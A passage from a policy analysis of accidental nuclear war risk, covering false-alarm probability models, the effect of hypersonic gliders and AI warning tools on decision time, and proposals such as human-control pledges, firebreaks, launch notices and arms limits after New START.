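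The planned American interceptors in orbit would have even less time if they were to hit missiles during boost, while the rocket is still burning. Attacking then is attractive because the plume is bright and a glider has not yet begun to manoeuvre. On Blair's figures, satellites detect a launch after about one minute and the engines burn for four to seven minutes. An interceptor 600 kilometres away, travelling at 5 kilometres per second, would need two minutes to arrive. That would leave one minute to identify the rocket and decide to fire if it burns for four minutes, and four minutes if it burns for seven.

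On Blair's schedule, the warning teams may still be rating their confidence in an attack at minute 4, by which time the quickest missiles have burned out. The president could not take part in a decision that fast, so either officers would need authority in advance to fire, or software would have to do it.

A mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, and a defence that worked could make leaders more willing to wait instead of launching under attack. But the software would have only about a minute to tell a missile attack from a satellite launch or a test, and shooting down a rocket over Russian or Chinese territory in peacetime would be an act of war. During a crisis, Moscow or Beijing might also mistake a volley of interceptors for the start of an attack on its own forces.

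Russia could also respond to the American missile shield by attacking satellites. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that the shield has encouraged Russia to invest in nuclear weapons for use against large groups of satellites, including those owned by private companies. Interceptors that hit missiles during boost would give Russia a reason to use such a weapon before launching any missiles, because doing so afterwards would be too late. An American president would then have to judge whether a nuclear explosion in space, which might have killed nobody, was the first step of an attack on the United States.

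## How much could the chance of accidental nuclear use change?

No government has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so the likelihood can't be calculated from past cases. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight handle the same problem with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the American cryptographer Martin Hellman argues that the method could also reveal routes to nuclear war that people would otherwise overlook, though he warns that it is hard to apply to deterrence.

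### Alarms that outlast the clock

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps that would follow a missile warning. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they were prepared to launch on warning, and that both superpowers would probably adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Based on NORAD's record of alarms, they estimated that a lengthy crisis would then have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

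A rough calculation shows how the figure can be so high. Between 1977 and 1984 American officers held an average of 144 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats, so a 30-day crisis would include about 12. Suppose an alarm takes 3.5 minutes to clear on average, leaders have ten minutes to decide, and alarms end at random moments. About 6% of alarms would then last longer than ten minutes, and there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the 12 did.

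That is the chance of an unresolved alarm during a crisis. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises happen, and a leader facing such an alarm could still wait. If a crisis came once in 50 years and leaders launched in response to half of the unresolved alarms, the chance of war would be about 0.5% a year.

A second danger is that a new alarm might arrive before officers have cleared the last one, so that each seems to confirm the other (Sennott, *Overlapping False Alarms*, 1988). The yearly number of overlaps is roughly the square of the yearly number of alarms, multiplied by the average length of an alarm in years. At 144 alarms a year, each lasting 3.5 minutes, one overlap would occur about every seven years. Doubling the number of alarms would quadruple the number of overlaps.

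In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), US Navy lieutenant Marsh objected to counting these conferences as false alarms because many of them concerned real launches, such as Soviet tests. The number of conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new rules about when to hold a conference. Marsh counted only six false alarms, about one a year.

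If the United States required a warning from only one kind of sensor before launching, the wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year, provided the president chose to retaliate. If it required warnings from both satellites and radar, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is about 1 in 19,500, so Marsh put the expected wait at 19,467 years or more.

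The second figure holds only if the two alarms are independent. If one alarm in 100 came from a fault in shared software that showed the same false attack on both systems, the wait would fall to about 100 years.

### A model with uncertain inputs

The most detailed public estimate comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Despite the word "inadvertent" in the title, they studied accidental use by the United States or Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the different routes to accidental use and the events that would have to occur together on each. They multiplied the chances of the events along each route, then added the results. Because they did not know the inputs, they gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

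| Input | Range used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to clear an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
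| American decision time in a crisis, land-based missiles | 15 to 25.5 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| Russian decision time in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0 to 1 minute | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious alarm in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The average result was a 2% chance of accidental nuclear war each year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

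About half of the risk in the main version came from crises, although the average inputs imply that the two countries would spend only about 14 hours a year in one. Barrett and colleagues assumed that warning crews accept weaker evidence of an attack when tension is high. They quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD once gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and needed any two of the three for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. AI tools could have the same effect if they made the intelligence look more alarming than it was, even if they didn't affect the sensors.

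The launch probability is the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues estimated it with a standard statistical rule, which gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) for an event that has never happened in n opportunities. They counted one opportunity in calm times, the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, in which a leader considered launching and did not. The rule therefore gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch on the next such alarm.

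That case may not have happened as they describe it. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that no disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed that Russia activated its leaders' terminals that day, and that some evidence suggests officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. If the terminals were not activated that day, n falls to zero and the rule gives one in two, so the estimated danger would rise because the incident was less serious than people had thought.

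The rule also affects how far improved warning software reduces risk in the model. Cutting false alarms by a given proportion reduced the estimated risk by a smaller proportion. With fewer past alarms, there were fewer examples of officers dismissing them, so the estimated chance that officers would pass the next one up to a leader rose. This increase comes from the statistical method, not from observations of crews.

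Barrett and colleagues checked their result against history. The 37 years without an accidental launch between 1975 and 2012 rule out a yearly chance above about 8%, at the usual 95% standard. This is a weak test because the record only modestly favours a yearly chance of 0.02% over one of 2%. The probability of 37 years without an accidental launch would be 99% at the lower figure and 47% at the higher one.

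### Estimates of nuclear war by any route

Other estimates cover every route to nuclear war. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem, which updates a starting estimate as evidence arrives, and put the chance of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945 at more than 50%, or about 1% a year if the risk was constant. That estimate included a crisis that led directly to nuclear war, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalated. Hellman's rough estimate was also about 1% a year from all causes. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is almost as high. Either false alarms account for most of the risk and deliberate escalation for little of it, which few strategists believe, or at least one estimate is wrong.

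Surveys of experts give lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked 110 specialists and 41 people with strong forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5% and the median forecaster at 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly. These figures exclude smaller nuclear attacks, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of the chance of any nuclear war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) collects older estimates by academics and statesmen and stresses how uncertain both the likelihood and the consequences are.

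*Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, a 2023 post by Aird and Aldred for the research group Rethink Priorities, rates the importance of particular technologies instead of giving probabilities. It rates hypersonic missiles medium to low, AI in nuclear command medium, and both better detection of nuclear launchers and advances in AI generally medium to high. Aird and Aldred call the post shallow and the ratings very rough guesses. The ratings also cover how destructive a war would be.

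### A formula for the effect of lost minutes

A simpler model cannot give a trustworthy total, but it can show how the risk responds to each change. Let N be the number of false alarms a year serious enough to reach a leader, T the decision time, τ (the Greek letter tau) the average time it takes to expose an error, and q the chance that a leader launches on an alarm still unresolved at the deadline. The expected number of accidental launches a year is

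N × e^(−T/τ) × q

where e is about 2.718. The middle term is the share of alarms that outlast the decision time. Barrett and colleagues used the same expression for unresolved alarms in a crisis.

Every input in the table below is invented. The starting values are one serious alarm every ten years, eight minutes to decide, an average of two minutes to expose an error, and a one-in-ten chance of launching on an unresolved alarm.

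| Case | N | T (minutes) | τ (minutes) | q | Chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Decision time halves | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
| Decision time halves and crews expose errors twice as fast | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| The same, but AI advice trebles the chance of launching | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05% |
| Gliders cost two minutes and make errors slower to expose | 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
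| AI removes 80% of alarms but makes leaders three times as ready to believe the rest | 0.02 | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.01% |

Halving the decision time T raises the risk about sevenfold, because T is in the exponent. The exponent depends only on the ratio of T to τ, so exposing errors twice as fast cancels the effect of halving T. The risk is proportional to both N and q, so tripling q triples the risk.

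A glider might cut two minutes from the flight from Russia to the eastern United States, which alone would multiply the starting risk by about 2.7. Gliders also delay the radar evidence that has exposed past errors. If that delay raised τ from two minutes to three, the combined effect would be as large as halving the decision time. Submarine missiles can already cut decision time further. If one left no time to decide, the middle term would equal 1 and the yearly chance would be 1%, about 55 times the starting value. That figure is too pessimistic because it assumes every alarm concerns such a missile.

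### Evidence for each input

Researchers know most about decision time, because flight times follow from physics and Blair's schedule covers most of the rest. Barrett and colleagues found that their results were especially sensitive to decision time and to whether the apparent attack came from land or sea. When they assumed that both countries kept missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that a submarine attack would give as much warning as a land-based one, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

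Much less is known about how quickly crews detect errors. Sennott's 3.5 minutes is the midpoint between a reported minimum of one minute and a single alarm that lasted six. In the simple formula, with the other inputs at their starting values, increasing τ from one minute to six raises the yearly chance from 0.0003% to 0.26%, nearly 800 times as much.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that four major alarms probably lasted under ten minutes each. That fits a short average, but the starting value of two minutes may be too low for serious cases. With a two-minute average, only one alarm in 20 would last at least six minutes, as the November 1979 alarm did. A Soviet alarm in January 1978 lasted longer than a quick check should have taken. A commander showing a Far Eastern radar to a visiting Party official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The resulting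 alarm of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and officers canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, Podvig writes.

The exponential form is a guess, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on mathematical reasoning more than data. It implies that an error that has lasted ten minutes is no more likely to be discovered in the next minute than a new one. In practice, the evidence may arrive all at once, when missiles should have appeared on radar. Losing two minutes might then make no difference, or it might remove the only good check. AI might shorten τ, but the Space Force's trial measured how many false tracks its software removed, not how quickly crews recognized the remaining ones as false.

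The public American figures for N end in the mid-1980s, when NORAD stopped releasing them. They show fewer than one threat assessment conference a year, and no conference with the president. The starting value of 0.1 is therefore closer to a cautious assumption than a measurement. N and q also cannot vary independently, because anyone who counts milder alarms in N must also assume that leaders are less likely to act on them.

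Shorter flights can also lead militaries to deliberately accept a higher N. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American warning manual from 2011, released under freedom of information law. The manual requires unambiguous warning of attacks on the United States, but puts speed first for shorter-range missiles in a regional war. It accepts an "increased likelihood of false event reports" in those cases because troops have little time to take cover. The manual may since have been replaced, and these warnings go mainly to regional commanders. But in a war with dual-capable missiles, a false report could also reach people who advise on nuclear use.

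There is almost no direct evidence about q. Most participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation launched, but they had been told that analysts were highly confident in the warning. The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching suggests a much lower figure, and Podvig adds that operators expected their equipment to be wrong. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive a strike but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, so a leader who believed it had little reason to launch on a warning.

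Russia's published doctrine now suggests otherwise. Its 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were headed for it or its allies. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means", a phrase broad enough to include gliders and aircraft. Podvig thinks such statements may serve mainly to keep an enemy uncertain.

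### What the formula leaves out

A single yearly average doesn't show how the inputs change together in a crisis, when forces are moving, crews are tired and leaders expect an attack. Suppose a crisis fills 1% of the time, and that during it serious alarms come five times as often, errors take four minutes to expose instead of two, and q rises to 0.5. The crisis would add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of war, nearly twice as much as the other 99% of the time. A technology that only slightly affected peacetime warning could therefore raise the yearly chance of war substantially if it made crises longer or more frequent.

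The formula also treats alarms as independent of each other. A software fault shared by several warning centres could cause a run of alarms in one night, and leaders who had dismissed the first might believe a later one. A fault could also hide the evidence that would reveal it, in which case extra minutes to check the alarm would not help.

Leaders who have decided in advance to ride out an attack would not launch no matter how little time they had, so for them q is zero and gliders do not change this risk. But a government that feared losing its mobile launchers to AI tracking and fast missiles might abandon that policy. The two technologies could then have their largest effect by raising q, through decisions made years before any alarm.

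The formula does not cover deliberate escalation. It also does not cover a conventional glider strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear one, because the missiles are real and better sensors would only confirm that they are coming.

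## What would reduce these risks?

In the formula for accidental launches, a measure can lower the risk by reducing the number of serious alarms, giving leaders longer to decide, exposing errors sooner, or making leaders less willing to fire on an unresolved alarm. Diplomats have made the most progress on a different measure, a promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise requires little change from nuclear-armed states, since none of them is known to have planned otherwise.

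### Promises that a person will decide

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Most other nuclear powers have made similar statements, though the statements cover different steps between a warning and a launch. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, collects the main ones. News India Times reports India's in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

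| Commitment | Made by | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing leaders' decisions and to carrying them out |
| Presidents' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision |
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decisions |
| Report to a treaty conference, 2026 | United States | Informing the president's decisions and carrying them out |
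| Report to the same conference, May 2026 | Russia | No particular step; people play "a decisive role" |
| Statement at the UN, October 2026 | India | The decision |

American law is narrower than American policy. Section 1638 says only that AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", and it is a statement of policy, so it sets no tests or penalties. The 2022 document and the Trump administration's 2026 document also use the word "informing", which covers the warning and advice a president receives. The joint statement with China doesn't include that word.

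International texts have been inconsistent about the promise on nuclear weapons. The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included it, but the published version does not. A summit in Seoul put similar words into its "Blueprint for Action" in 2024, and the United States endorsed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The next summit in the series, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, lacked American, Russian and Chinese support.

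### The UN resolution

States without nuclear weapons want a broader rule. Mexico proposed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December. The resolution, which is not legally binding, "demands" human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to voluntarily tell other governments how they put those policies into practice.

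The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives some of their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan said it left out risks outside command systems and differences in how much states disclose.

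The Western complaint describes the resolution accurately, since the resolution's only paragraph on benefits is about verifying disarmament. But the complaint is a weak reason to oppose a rule that overlaps heavily with what the same three governments promised in 2022. The United States had a more basic objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology.

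The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. India spoke on it in October, but by early December the press had not reported a new vote. On 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

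Russia's preferred forum, talks among the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, has shown few results so far. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Kimball, 2026) reports that officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October, and that none of the governments has described what they discussed. The same five have helped fund a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026). The centre opened a forum on military AI in October, but its head was vague about what the forum would do.

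### What "human control" leaves out

A faulty display once convinced Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that the United States would have to strike back at the Soviet Union. If Carter had given the order, humans would have made the decision and carried it out, and the war would have been consistent with nearly every promise in the table. For this reason, an article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking charge of nuclear weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". The danger comes earlier, in the warnings and advice that shape what the decision-maker believes.

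The promises that include "informing" decisions do cover those earlier steps, but nobody has defined what they require. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that states have not agreed which actions must stay under human oversight, or whether a person must approve each step ("in the loop") or need only watch and be able to intervene ("on the loop"). States also define "command, control and communications" differently. The American definition includes watching for attack, while China's refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The same UN demand could therefore cover American warning software but not Chinese warning software.

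Requiring human approval at each step may not help much either, because an officer could meet the requirement by accepting every track that a classifier marks as real.

### Firebreaks, tests and audits

Some researchers want to build the principle into the systems themselves. The Arms Control Association, the European Leadership Network (a London-based think tank) and a research group at Berkeley run a joint project on what they call firebreaks. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes their plan to draw up a menu of specific safeguards, test them in exercises for American conditions, and then ask experts on other countries' forces whether they would work there. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funds the project.

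Kimball describes a firebreak as an automatic block in a command system that stops any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. For example, the network might block a message that raises the alert level unless it carries a code that only an officer holds. A classifier that wrongly reported an attack could then display a warning but could not trigger anything else. Kimball would also keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems and forbid AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war.

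A block between AI software and nuclear launch systems would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for an American "dead hand". It would also stop a software fault from spreading through connected networks, which becomes more important as the Pentagon joins its nuclear and conventional command systems. A similar block could prevent targeting software from assigning a conventional missile to a warning radar or a possible nuclear launcher until a senior officer had agreed. But planners would have to know which targets were nuclear, and for dual-capable missiles they often don't.

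A firebreak would not protect against a convincing false warning, because an officer who believes the warning will supply the code. It could also hold up a valid order if the people who had to approve it were dead. Soviet planners built Perimeter because they feared this. Kimball's proposed ban on AI in targeting would rule out some of the planning tools that Peters wants.

Keeping sensors independent addresses false warnings more directly. In the earlier example, agreement between two independent sensors made an attack 91% likely on a quiet day. If the same software processed data from both, a confirmed alarm would be more likely true than false only if a shared fault occurred in fewer than about 1 in 110,000 checks. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 340,000 realistic tests without one shared fault. They could avoid the problem by continuing to process one sensor's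 data with older, separate software. This would be somewhat slower and less accurate, since the older software would miss anything only the AI could have found in that data. No public rule requires the Pentagon's newest project, which would merge data from many sources, to keep such a separate channel.

A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a common standard for testing all AI in the American nuclear system. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when given data like those it would handle in service. They would also observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and have specialists stage attacks on the software and its users together. The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would run the tests, and AI specialists would join the council that approves nuclear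 weapons programmes.

Testing the operators along with the software is the most useful part, because a model that is right 99% of the time may still make a crew worse at spotting the 1% of cases it gets wrong. But Shanahan points out that no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis, and he thinks exercises and war games are necessary but not enough. A demanding standard might also delay software that reduces risk, such as the classifier for false missile tracks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a commentary in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI can make planning and maintenance safer and more efficient, so long as people keep the critical judgements. After a workshop in February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the government had no guidance on adding AI to nuclear command, and the federation's own framework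 is only a proposal.

In September 2026 the Arms Control Association also called for independent audits and for regular reports by the military on how it uses AI in nuclear operations. Secrecy is an obstacle, because an auditor's list of weaknesses in a warning system would be useful to an enemy. But Congress's auditors examined NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and published much of what they found.

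### Giving leaders more time

A leader who waits until the warheads should have landed doesn't need to judge the warning, because by then it will be clear whether the attack was real. Ending reliance on launch under attack would therefore remove the route to accidental war that the formula describes, however gliders change the time leaders have to decide. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. William Odom and Bruce Blair argued for similar changes decades ago.

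The main objection is still Harold Brown's argument that the chance of a prompt launch helps to deter an attack on the silos. The number of warheads needed for such an attack weakens this argument. Each Minuteman normally carries one warhead, so the 400 silos hold about a quarter of the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side to deploy. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would use 800, more than half its own allowance, and would still face the submarines. The attack would look more attractive to an enemy that could use conventional weapons or was no longer limited to 1,550 warheads.

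American policy since Reagan has tried to keep the deterrent effect without relying on a prompt launch, but in a real alert an officer would still tell the president that the silo-based missiles were about to be destroyed. Simple changes to the briefing could reduce the pressure to launch. The list of options could include waiting, since adding that option made more people decline to launch in Weiner's survey experiment. The STRATCOM commander could also be required to say whether radar had confirmed the attack.

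As of late 2026, American policy is still to keep the ability to launch under attack. Russia's published doctrine has become more permissive about responding to a launch, and China seems to be moving towards launch under attack.

Countries could also lower alert levels by storing warheads apart from missiles, so that nobody could launch within minutes, whether by mistake or without authority. Every year since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution calling for lower alert levels. Critics answer that in a crisis both sides would hurry to put the warheads back, and the first to finish would have a temporary advantage. If one country needed 12 hours and its rival 24, the slower one would spend 12 hours fearing an attack it could not answer. That danger is much smaller if both have missile submarines at sea, so lowering alert levels is safest for silo missiles in countries that don't depend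 on those missiles. Russia keeps few submarines on patrol, so it would find lower alert levels harder to accept.

Countries whose nuclear forces can survive an attack risk less by waiting. Building such forces has broad support because it needs no agreement with an enemy, but it is expensive. The United States plans to spend at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years on replacing nearly all its nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo. Some of that money will buy new silo missiles, which maintain the pressure to launch early. A rival may also see extra missile trucks or submarines as a build-up. China may be expanding its nuclear forces partly to make them survivable, but Washington treats the expansion as a threat.

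Keeping each side's missile submarines away from the other's coasts would also lengthen warning times, and the model by Barrett and colleagues suggests it could cut the risk of accidental war by about two-thirds. But navies hide their submarines so well that neither side could check that the other was complying.

### Notices and separate missiles

Advance notice of a missile launch helps warning crews avoid mistaking a test for an attack. The United States and Russia have agreed to notify each other of launches, as have Russia and China, but China and the United States have no such agreement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* rates a three-way agreement among the more achievable steps. China has resisted calls for new commitments, but it notified the United States before long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The article also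 proposes that China set up a round-the-clock risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow. The United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the heightened American alert was not aimed at Russia.

An agreement on launch notices would need wider terms to cover all gliders. The American–Russian agreement covers intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, so it leaves out shorter-range gliders such as Dark Eagle. Notices would help more if they also named the impact area, because a third country that saw a test glider turn towards it could then judge whether the turn was planned. Notices cannot prevent false alarms caused by faults inside a warning system, like those of 1979 and 1980. They also fail if they don't reach the warning crews, as happened in Russia in 1995. An attacker would rarely want to give notice in wartime.

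Separating nuclear from conventional missiles would make a launch easier to interpret. A government could use different missile types for the two roles, base them far apart and put them under different commands. But duplicate bases and missiles cost money, and an enemy would still have to trust the owner's claim about which warhead a missile carried. Acton expects governments to keep their ambiguous missiles.

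Governments are mostly mixing nuclear and conventional forces rather than separating them. One Chinese DF-26 brigade reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions, and STRATCOM, which commands U.S. nuclear forces, will control the use of Dark Eagle, a conventional weapon. The United States could give control of Dark Eagle to a regional command without needing another country's agreement, and would lose little by doing so.

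### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia's Avangard glider counted under these limits because it rides on a ballistic missile that the treaty covered. On the American reading of the treaty, a glider on a new kind of rocket might not have counted. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, so in the treaty's last years each side relied on its own intelligence to check compliance.

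New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. President Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a new agreement. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. American officials want the next treaty to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including its new types. China answers that its arsenal is much smaller and that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first.

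On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no limits, steps towards limits or measures to manage risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That may be a small opening, or Xi may only have been polite as host. China broke off its last formal nuclear talks with the United States, held in November 2023, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

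Two proposals would set limits without a full treaty. Kimball suggests freezing long-range launchers at present numbers. Russia and the United States each have under 800, China has about 550, counting empty silos, and Britain and France together have about 96. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could stay within that limit even if it filled every launcher. Satellites can count silos and submarines, so neither proposal would need inspectors at first.

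But satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Russia could replace ten Avangard gliders with 60 ordinary warheads on the same rockets and stay within a freeze on launchers. Neither proposal would affect the DF-17, Dark Eagle or other regional gliders, which create most of the confusion about what a missile carries. A limit on gliders alone would not add much warning time either, because a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives sooner. Such limits would do more to slow growth in the number of fast weapons, and so in the size of the salvo a government might have to interpret.

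### Could anyone verify limits on software?

An inspector can count silos, but software takes up no space, looks the same from outside whatever it does, and can change within minutes of the inspector leaving. The Federation of American Scientists' memo notes that countries may have no way to verify that people control other countries' nuclear weapons. Verification is hard even for outsiders with many documents, as Russia's command post in the Urals shows.

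Showing a rival the code would not settle the matter, and would reveal weaknesses that the rival could attack. Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of a program, which does not reveal the program's contents but changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could compare fingerprints from one visit to the next. But the first fingerprint would not show what the program does, and the inspector could not be sure that crews would use the same computer in a crisis.

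Physical arrangements are somewhat easier to check. Visitors could see whether a warning centre had a separate display for raw radar data, or whether launch crews still had to enter a code by hand. A government could stage such a visit, but it would also have to keep up the pretence with its own staff, some of whom might talk.

Whether an agreement needs verification depends on what a government would gain by cheating. Faulty software that can trigger a state's missiles endangers that state as much as its rivals, so each state has good reason to adopt tests, firebreaks and independent sensors even if nobody else does. Agreements on these safeguards can work as exchanges of good practice, and Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states begin by telling each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. A ban on software that searches for an enemy's mobile launchers would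 need verification, because a government that secretly kept the software would gain an advantage over those that gave it up. No proposal for checking such a ban looks workable, so countries worried about this software will probably have to rely on more trucks, better hiding places and submarines.
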